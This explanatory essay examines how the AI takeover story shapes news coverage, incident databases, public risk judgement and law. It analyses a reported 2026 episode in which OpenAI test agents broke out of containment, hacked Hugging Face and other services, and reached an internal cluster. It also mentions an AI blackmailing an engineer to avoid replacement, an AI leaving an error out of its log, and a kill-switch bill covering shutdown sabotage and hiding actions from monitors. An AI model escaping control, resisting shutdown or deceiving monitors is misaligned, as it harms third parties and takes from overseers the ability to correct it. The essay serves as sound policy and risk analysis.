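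This shows that people talk about AI takeover often enough, and in distinctive enough words, for software to identify it as a theme. The theme is not necessarily dominant, because even a minor subject can form a cluster if it has its own vocabulary. The researchers treat the clusters as building blocks that people can combine to suit their purposes. For example, an entrepreneur might link computer chips to a new industrial revolution, while a critic might link them to fear of uncontrolled AI.

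### What the counts cannot see

Word counts don't distinguish writers who endorse the takeover story from those who doubt it or make fun of it. In July 2026, a search for "rogue" would have found the headlines that said OpenAI's models had gone rogue, and also Live Science's headline that said they hadn't. Corrections have to mention the claim they correct, so a well-debunked story can produce a higher count than one that nobody challenged. Many people who use the word "Terminator" seem to be simply talking about films, since it appears alongside "RoboCop" and "Bumblebee" in the Twitter clusters of Anthis and colleagues.

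Human readers do better than keywords but still disagree. In the study by Ryazanov and colleagues, one of the two readers marked 16 of the 200 danger sentences from before ChatGPT as references to fiction or text that a chatbot had produced, while the other marked none. If two specialists can't agree on whether a danger is fictional, an automated count of takeover stories will have a wide margin of error.

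Averages also hide bursts of attention. Suppose existential risk appears in 7 percent of articles about AI's harms over three years, but in half of them during one week when a single break-in dominates the news. That week would hardly change the three-year average, even though its coverage may be the only AI news many people see that year. The figure of half is invented, but attention to AI does come in bursts, such as the six-fold rise after ChatGPT's launch.

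The article collections in these studies all end by October 2024, before Claude's fictional engineer, Moltbook and the Hugging Face break-in. They cover a period when most people knew AI as a chatbot or an image generator, and few real events resembled the takeover plot. They therefore can't show whether the press kept a sense of proportion in July 2026.

These researchers counted subjects, danger words and clusters of vocabulary, which all overlap with the takeover story, but none of them counted the story itself. A direct count would need people to read a random sample of articles and record which parts of the plot each one uses, whether the writer accepts them, and whether the headline matches the text. The evidence so far suggests that existential risk was a minor subject in coverage of AI's harms between 2022 and 2024. Without a direct count, nobody knows how often journalists used the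 plot to tell stories about other subjects.

### From an event to a database entry

The two best-known AI incident databases are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Allaham and colleagues point out in the 27-country study that both document incidents as the news media describe them. People often turn to incident databases when they want facts about AI harm instead of headlines.

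Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Its editors then decide whether the report describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. The OECD's monitor is more automated, using software to scan the news, group articles about the same event and classify what they describe.

The pharmacy's tenfold overdose shows what has to happen before a harm appears in either database. Someone at the hospital has to notice the wrong dose and trace it to the software instead of blaming a nurse. A patient's family, a lawyer or a member of staff has to tell a reporter. An editor has to think the story is worth running, and the article has to mention AI clearly enough for a volunteer or a program to recognise it. Finally, a person or program has to decide whether the event is already on file. If any of these steps fails, the patient's kidney damage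 will be missing from the database.

The number of recorded incidents is therefore the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = harmful events × share that reach the news × share of those that the database picks up

The number of incidents in a database depends on how many harmful events occur, what share of them the press reports, and what share of those the database picks up. Only the first is about harm. Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur each year, the press reports 2 percent of them, and the database picks up every reported event. It records 20 incidents. If the press reports 6 percent the next year because it has become more interested, the database records 60. Recorded AI incidents have tripled, although the number of harmful events is the same.

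These numbers are invented, but press coverage of AI did grow more than six-fold within a year in the sample of Ryazanov and colleagues. ChatGPT also led far more people to use AI, so the number of harmful events probably rose too. A rising incident count could therefore reflect more harm, more press attention or both.

### One event, many reports

How a database handles duplicate reports determines what its totals mean. For their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues collected 2,724 articles that the AI Incident Database had filed under 529 incidents between January 2017 and June 2023, or about five articles per incident. Quoting the number of reports as the number of incidents would exaggerate the total about five-fold. The database has added reports since then, so these figures show how it is organised, not how large it is now.

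Grouping the articles solves only part of the problem, because an editor still has to decide what counts as one event. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, used accounts on four other services and later gained access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An editor could reasonably file this as one incident or several. A single announcement can also cover separate events, as when Anthropic disclosed three incidents at once. These decisions change the yearly total even though the damage is the same.

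Duplicate articles make the task harder. Ryazanov and colleagues first retrieved 15,539 articles and removed 4,827 as complete or near duplicates. Some appeared because the team searched for several keywords, and others because news sites republish the same article under a new headline. In 2017, the Indian outlets that took the Facebook chatbot story from one news agency added many articles but no new facts. A database that groups articles well would treat them all as one event, but it would still need to record that the event was a test finding in which nobody was harmed.

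If editors or software rely on the first articles about an incident, a database entry may repeat the takeover story, such as the claim that bots "invented a secret language" or that a drone "killed" its operator. Vice rewrote its drone story within hours, and a database entry based on the first version would have needed the same correction. The two databases also define an incident differently, so a dramatic near miss might add to one total but not the other.

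### Harms without a story

Some harms are unlikely to reach the news. A person denied a mortgage by biased software usually gets a refusal letter that doesn't mention the software. Environmental damage builds up gradually, which may help explain why it appeared in under 2 percent of the articles in the 27-country study. That study included only articles in English and none from Latin America, and any database built from the same news will have the same gaps.

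Yet the databases would be worse without journalists. Companies have little reason to publicise harms their own products cause. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands and the problems of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In both cases the harm was spread across many people, who could not easily have seen the pattern. Harms like these can enter a database only after a reporter has spent a long time turning them into a story.

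No published study appears to compare how much coverage AI harms receive with how severe they are. Allaham and colleagues come closest. They are surprised that hate speech, pornographic deepfakes and damage to mental health get so little attention, given what these harms do to the people affected, but this is their judgement rather than a finding based on measured severity.

For such a study, researchers would need a list of harms from outside the incident databases, such as hospital records, court files or insurance claims, and would then have to check which of those harms made the news. Grading the severity of each incident in a database and counting the articles about it would be easier, but it would leave out every incident that the press ignored, and those matter most to the comparison.

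## How the takeover story changes readers' judgement of risk

Counting articles shows how often journalists write about dangerous AI, but not what readers believe afterwards. Critics of takeover headlines make three claims, often without distinguishing them: that the story makes people more afraid of AI, that it draws concern away from the harm AI is already doing, and that it makes people's estimates of risk less accurate. A headline could have any of these effects without the others. For example, it might make someone who thought AI was harmless both more afraid and more accurate about the risk.

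Psychologists identified most of the ways a story can alter a judgement by asking people about floods, murders and reactor accidents, long before chatbots existed. Researchers have tested AI headlines directly only in the last few years, and they found smaller effects than one might expect from the older work.

### What comes to mind first

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut availability in 1973. In one of their experiments, they played people a list of 39 names and asked whether it contained more men or more women. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was in the majority.

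People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples. This usually works, because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when an example is memorable for some other reason. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. Participants generally overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes and stroke.

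Famous fictional AIs such as Skynet are easy to recall. Someone who wonders how AI might harm a hospital patient may think of HAL killing his crew before they think of a misplaced decimal point. But people also remember the news, where Allaham and colleagues found economic risks far more often than existential ones. If availability affects how people judge AI risks as it affects how they judge causes of death, coverage of jobs should make job losses seem likely too, and perhaps likelier than a takeover.

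### Why a fuller story seems more likely

Takeover headlines often include a motive as well as an act, as when an AI blackmails an engineer to avoid replacement. Every added detail is one more thing that could be false. If A is the act and B is the motive, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The last term can't be more than 1, so the act and motive together can't be more probable than the act alone. People often judge the more detailed account to be more probable, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

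In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman showed that professionals make this error too. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, so the forecasters rated the more demanding outcome more than three times as likely. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

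The same thing happened with 245 students in Canada. They estimated a 2.2 percent chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1 percent chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

The forecasters' estimates may be defensible. Each group saw only one version of the question, and the version that mentioned Poland showed its readers a plausible route to a diplomatic break that they might not have considered. On this view, those readers answered reasonably, and the people who saw only the suspension gave too low an estimate because they had not thought of that route.

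The defence doesn't work for another of the experiments, in which 115 students saw both statements side by side. They were asked whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The longer statement can't be more probable, but 58 percent chose it. When it instead gave the age of an unrelated man, which didn't help to explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29 percent.

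Critics reply that people who see both statements may take the shorter one to mean "a heart attack, but not over 55", which would make their choice sensible. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the forecasters can't have read their question that way, because they never saw the other version. Each experiment therefore answers an objection to the other, although a critic could still explain the two results separately.

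In the test most like a rogue-AI headline, Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked students to rank possible police findings by likelihood. Some lists said that he had killed an employee, while others added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. The share of students who ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction was 23 percent without the motive and 50 percent with it. Adding a motive tended to have this effect when the motive was reasonable and fairly likely but would not have come to mind unprompted.

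The claim that a hospital's AI left an error out of its log is puzzling. It makes better sense as a story if the AI did so to avoid being replaced, and readers may believe this longer claim more readily, even though it needs more evidence.

The takeover plot has five parts, and all of them must happen for the story to come true. Suppose, for illustration, that each part had a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier parts had happened. The chance of the complete story would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, even though each step is likely. This does not show that a loss of control is improbable. The film plot is only one way it could happen, so the broader claim that people will somehow lose control of AI must be at least as probable as the film plot.

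Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them to estimate probabilities. One reason is that scenarios make a plan that succeeds step by step seem more likely than a failure that can happen in many unlikely ways. Dosing software can go wrong through a misplaced decimal point, a mixed-up patient record, a wrong unit or a power cut, and none of these makes a good story. Thinking in scenarios could therefore lead people to overestimate the risk of a takeover and underestimate the risk of ordinary accidents. Yudkowsky asks readers to count the details that their favourite futurist attaches to a prediction, which is good advice for reading researchers' detailed catastrophe scenarios as well as newspaper headlines.

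### Absorbed in a story

Being absorbed in a film may itself affect what a viewer believes. Green and Brock (2000) studied this kind of absorption, which they call transportation, in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They had 97 students read a nine-page true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. Half the copies looked like a newspaper report and half like a piece in a fiction magazine. The students then answered questions about the world, such as how often stabbings happen, and used a 15-item scale to rate how absorbed they had been.

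The more absorbed students gave higher estimates of violence, averaging 11.35 against 10.26 for the less absorbed, on an index made from two questions with eight options each. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Labelling the story as fiction or news made no difference to how absorbed the readers were and almost none to their beliefs. Among students who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the story was fiction gave slightly higher estimates of violence than those who thought it was news.

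Green and Brock tested whether these differences arose because people who already thought the world was violent were also more easily absorbed. They had measured the beliefs of 50 students weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 people, they gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and the story then had less effect on those readers' beliefs.

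Writers who mention Skynet often add that it is fictional, as the Associated Press did twice in its "Skynet Day" article. Green and Brock's results suggest that this reminder may do little to undo what someone has already learned from a film. But their participants read nine pages, while a headline takes seconds to read and can at most remind people of a film they saw years ago. How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. In a later review, Green and Appel (2024) write that a story changes people "at least temporarily".

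Yudkowsky calls the mistake of relying on such stories "generalization from fictional evidence". LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, an entry on a discussion site that hosts his 2007 essay on the subject, traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003. It defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a work of fiction. Even a hundred films about murderous computers would not be evidence of how real computers behave, because the writers needed a threat, and few people would pay to watch routine errors such as misfiled invoices.

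### Small accidents that seem to foretell large ones

Slovic's research helps to explain why an event that hurts nobody can cause so much alarm. In a 1987 article, he discussed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Nobody died in the accident, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power, at enormous cost to the industry. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people feel they understand trains. Slovic attributed the difference to signal value, which is how much an accident seems to reveal about harm still to come. Signal value tends to be high when an accident involves a technology that people dread and do not understand.

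Many people took the Hugging Face break-in less as a loss of data than as a sign of what AI would do next. The pharmacy's tenfold overdose is worse for the patient, but hospitals made dosing errors long before AI, so strangers may see it as just another one. The takeover story can raise an event's signal value by giving readers an account of what the event might lead to.

An accident can signal that operators lack training or that a safety system doesn't work, and it is sensible for readers to worry more when they learn this. The takeover story becomes a problem when it leads them to see a warning that the event doesn't support.

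The behaviour of the people in charge also affects how readers judge risk. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about an agency dealing with a community's worries about a risk. Readers rated the risk as greater when a story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy than when it reported no such conflict, although the information about the risk was the same. Reports that OpenAI had missed warnings before the break-in could therefore have made readers more worried even without the takeover story.

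### When the resemblance reassures

A familiar story can also make a danger seem smaller. Kelsey Piper objected to *Terminator* comparisons partly because she thought people who picture armed robots and a time traveller would decide that AI risk as a whole is ridiculous. skluug suspects that many campaigners deny the resemblance for this reason, and thinks the denial will backfire. If a speaker insists the danger is nothing like the film and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners may wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something.

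Neither of them has data, but skluug gives an example, from an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, in which fiction seems to have helped. A comet struck Jupiter in 1994, the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out four years later, and efforts to prepare for asteroids won lasting support from both American parties. But people had also recently seen a real comet hit a planet, so the example doesn't establish how much the films contributed.

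People sometimes dismiss AI risk for reasons that do not depend on films. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles extreme risks, quotes a *Washington Post* article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and traced it to thought experiments.

Near misses can be reassuring too. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped disaster by luck. People judged the lucky manager almost as favourably as the successful one, although all three managers had made the same decisions. People who knew about earlier near misses also tended to choose the riskier option. In the pharmacy, staff who hear that a colleague caught the tenfold dose may conclude that the checks work and stop worrying about the software.

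In later experiments with a colleague, Dillon and Tinsley found that describing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened made people more cautious, while describing it as a disaster that did not happen made them less cautious. An alarming headline may therefore do some good. "Rogue hospital AI almost killed patient" misrepresents the software, but it might get the hospital to test an update sooner than a notice that the pharmacy's checks had worked would.

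### Testing headlines on 10,800 people

None of these experiments was about AI. The most direct test of AI headlines is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, and let nobody take part twice. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

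Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

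Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The ratings covered three things:

- capability, or how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the outcome;
- likelihood, or the chance that it would happen within ten years;
- impact, or how significant it would be if it did happen.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be considering both likelihood and impact when they answered it, so they asked about those separately in Study 2 and used all three questions in Study 3.

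The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
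|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
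| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The top rows support the claim that the story raises fear, with some qualifications. On a five-point scale, people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, and this result held in two separate studies. The increase was small, at 0.28 points, or 7 percent of the scale's range. The ratings also measured what people believed AI could do, which is not quite the same as fear.

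Even after reading about extinction, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than extinction, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents this as greater worry about present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the ratings show only that people consider extinction less likely. The objection is fair, because even someone who worries only about extinction should rate biased software, which already exists, as more likely.

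The last seven rows contain the finding that gives the paper its title. If stories about extinction drew concern away from present harms, those ratings should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only the rise in Study 1 was statistically significant after the adjustment. The LessWrong post therefore overstates the result when it says that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks.

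The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which would suggest distraction but just missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Study 3 had more participants and found a slight rise instead. A rough calculation from its published p-value gives a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect, so a small distraction effect is possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect that exists only in Britain.

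### Beyond the survey

Hoes and Gilardi tested general headlines about AI, so their results may not hold for reports of a particular incident, such as an AI going rogue at a named company the day before. Rewriting every headline in the style of *The New York Times* made the comparison fairer, but it may have removed the lurid wording that critics complain about. The control group read nothing, so some of the rise in the existential group could come from reading anything about AI.

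Participants also read only five headlines and answered straight away. Someone who sees frightening stories about AI every week for a year might respond differently, by becoming more worried or by getting used to them. Participants only rated harms on a scale, so the study doesn't show whether they would give money to a different cause or support a different law.

A survey can also miss distraction because asking people how likely AI is to cause job losses makes them think about job losses. A person could rate biased software as a serious problem when asked about it and otherwise never think about it. *Paper Summary*, a post about a study of American and Dutch readers, describes a method that researchers could adapt to test for this. People rank the events they think could cause human extinction before and after viewing media coverage of AI risk, and the researchers check whether AI has moved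 up the list or appeared on it for the first time. Researchers could instead ask people to list the AI harms that come to mind before and after reading a takeover headline, and see whether present harms drop off the list.

Wording may have a separate effect on how readers judge risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview published in September, suggests that attributing human traits to AI may make speculative dangers more vivid, but says researchers still need to test whether it plays a causal role. They could give readers two accurate accounts of the Hugging Face break-in that differ only in whether they describe the agents as having "decided" to attack. Opinion polls from before and after July 2026 can't isolate the effect of wording by themselves. People learned about the break-in and "Skynet Day" in the same week, so a rise in concern could be a response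 to either.

Frightening people may also do little to make them act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI regulation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but they may also prefer a particular answer.

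### Distraction outside people's heads

Much of the argument about distraction concerned advocacy groups and policy rather than individual readers. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's paper by admitting he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. As quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguished distraction in people's opinions, which the study measured, from distraction among the advocacy groups that influence policy. He thought the evidence was against the second kind too, because campaigners on long-term safety and on present harms had often benefited from each other's work. For example, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI followed months of warnings about extinction and still covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs.

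*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the distraction claim, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts worried that popular stories about superintelligence distract the public from pressing issues. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are better evidence about the public than the experts' impressions, but they don't measure how a foundation divides its budget.

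*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. In one version of this argument, such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harm. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT impressed people and this led to both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings did attract investment, there would still need to be evidence that the investment made people neglect present harms. The paper concedes that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. However, they could do this without mentioning extinction.

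### Fear and accuracy

To show that the takeover story makes people's estimates less accurate, researchers need to know the actual risk. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues could compare guesses about causes of death with official statistics, but nobody has such statistics for a future AI catastrophe. According to Hoes and Gilardi, the median machine learning researcher in one survey gave a 5 percent probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. If a frightening headline makes a reader more afraid and she raises her estimate from 1 percent to 4 percent, she moves closer to the median researcher, but nobody knows whether her new estimate is more accurate.

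Readers' judgements of risk are hard to check against expert opinion, because experts disagree. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Only 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5 percent chose the centralisation of power, which came second. If everyone had chosen at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk.

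Availability, or how easily a risk comes to mind, may also influence the experts. Over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their top concerns, but only twentieth for severity when specialists in that risk rated it. The study suggests that people may rely on what is salient when they judge risks outside their own field.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 short scenarios about AI from a set of 71. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, but thought the scenarios less likely to come true, which a simple theory of takeover panic would not predict. The scenarios ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", so the results provide only limited evidence about takeover in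 particular. The gap in perceived risk may also come from values, since two people can agree on how likely AI is to replace a judge but disagree about how bad that would be.

Researchers can find some errors in people's risk estimates without knowing the future. If someone thinks AI is more likely to become conscious and seize power than to seize power at all, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. Researchers could test whether takeover headlines make this mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, more common.

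Researchers could also ask readers about past incidents. Half of a group could read a takeover headline about an incident and the other half a plain one, and then everyone could say what happened and who was hurt. Hoes and Gilardi included questions about false beliefs in their surveys, but on subjects unrelated to AI. Vice's first headline about the Air Force drone would make a good test, because anyone who concludes from it that the Air Force ran the simulation is mistaken, whatever AI does in the future.

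## Who gets the blame, and which laws follow

People who accept an explanation of what went wrong often accept the remedy it implies. Readers who think the pharmacy's software defied doctors will want it switched off, while those who blame the skipped checks will want hospitals to test updates.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also fits two descriptions, and a legislator could have started from either. "The machine escaped" suggests that someone needs the power to shut the machine down, while "the company failed to contain its test" suggests liability for the damage, outside audits and security standards for laboratories.

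### Klonick's argument

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that the frightening description leads to the wrong laws. She wrote the article for the legal site Lawfare eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, and begins with three accounts of how it happened.

Enthusiasts thought the incident happened because OpenAI's models were so good. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" People worried about extinction agreed that the models were very good, and this alarmed them. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on this risk, compared such models to biological weapons and renewed his call for an international ban on superintelligence. Many security specialists thought instead that OpenAI had done its job badly. Dan Guido of the security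 company Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

Klonick's view is closest to that of the security specialists. She grants that OpenAI admitted lowering the models' guardrails, but thinks its announcement mostly described models so capable and persistent that they forced their way out. In her view, such an apology "doubles as an advertisement", and OpenAI made it while preparing to sell shares to the public. Even the help OpenAI offered was good for business, because Hugging Face joined a programme that gives trusted users access to the models' defensive skills.

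Klonick calls this pattern criti-hype, the technology historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its product and so helps to advertise it. Miotti's warning fits the definition well. She also applies the term to companies that warn about themselves, such as those whose executives sign open letters about extinction while racing to build the technology. But calling a claim criti-hype doesn't show that it is false. A critic who accurately describes what a model can do also advertises it. The August reports confirmed that OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws unknown to the makers of the software.

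Finally, Klonick claims that the existential framing "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses". A kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, but she thinks the problem is a company that disabled its own safeguards, set up containment badly and exposed another company to harm. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests.

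She also warns that a bad choice would be hard to undo, citing the rules behind cookie notices on websites. She thinks the government already has something close to a kill switch, because the Trump administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

### Was the disclosure a publicity stunt?

Some people accused OpenAI of arranging the break-in, though Klonick does not. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, quotes a social media user who told him the reports were "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, calls this ridiculous. OpenAI lost control of its models, they hacked a partner, the company failed to notice for days, and law enforcement got involved.

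The record supports him. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI was still asking, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. Using the attack as marketing would also have been risky, because the attack might have obliged OpenAI to stop work on the model. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has suitable safeguards, and Newton reports that safety experts thought the break-in showed such abilities.

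Newton also considers a more careful version of the claim, that OpenAI benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power. He doubts that any benefit outweighs the risk of a model that can't be controlled. He may well be right, but Klonick's argument doesn't require OpenAI to have benefited overall, because a company can be harmed by a failure and still use it to promote its product.

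Showing that OpenAI staged the break-in would require evidence of planning, and none has come to light. Klonick starts from the announcement's wording to argue that OpenAI described a real event to its own advantage, but the wording has more than one explanation. According to Newton, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones, because the government had made American companies restrict their models' security skills. OpenAI's offer of access therefore met a real need as well as gaining the company a customer. Klonick's account of OpenAI's motives is plausible, but she infers them from the announcement and its timing.

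### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Klonick's main example of a wrong remedy is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who later wrote of "kamikaze agents", and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement.

The bill covers AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The companies would also have to report any "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning of it.

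There are four kinds of covered incident:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

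If the department decided one of these had happened, it could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The department could fine it up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal $500 million, the revenue at which the law begins to cover a company.

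The sponsors used the language of the takeover story to promote the bill. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu warned that powerful AI systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention". Moran was milder and spoke of stewardship. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter, said the bill was good for business because "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed it as a step towards dealing with the risk of extinction. People with quite different stories about AI therefore supported the same bill.

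### Would it have applied to the break-in?

Lieu's office claimed that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the Hugging Face break-in. This is doubtful, because the bill only covers incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test when they got out. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.)

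A lawyer could argue that the bill's exclusion for red-teaming and "other structured testing" stopped applying once the agents broke into Hugging Face's live servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control those servers. On that reading, the break-in would probably count as a loss-of-control scenario because the agents went beyond their instructions, although neither company has reported deaths or damage anywhere near the bill's thresholds. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole run, including the break-in, was a test.

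It is also unclear which models the bill covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. That reading would exclude most of the agents in the attack, which ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which might include a model OpenAI kept for itself once one of its products made it a covered entity. The sponsors' press release doesn't settle the question, since it named only GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for few of the agents.

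Suppose the broader readings are right and every part of the bill applied.

The shutdown duty would have changed little, because OpenAI could already stop its own test runs but had not noticed that it needed to. Similarly, being able to switch off dosing software does not help a hospital until someone notices a misplaced decimal point.

An emergency order would have come too late for Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out a week before anyone knew whose they were. It might have been more useful inside OpenAI, where agents from another internal model got into a research cluster on 19 July.

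The bill's reporting duty would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report a break-in that it announced on 21 July. The duty would still have been an improvement, because it would have required OpenAI to report. But the bill exempts nonpublic information in such reports from freedom of information laws, so the public might have learned less from the report than from the announcement.

Reporting could have made more difference in May, when OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs during training. If training is not "structured testing", and if OpenAI had recognised those signs as a loss of control, it would have had to send the department a report in June. The department might therefore learn of a warning sign under the bill, but only if the company interprets its own behaviour strictly.

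The exclusion for testing is sensible because companies run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to file a report whenever it succeeded would have a reason to test less. But a test that affects another company's servers is also a real incident, and the bill does not clearly deal with that case. Klonick is right that a kill switch would not have fixed what went wrong in July.

### One law can do both

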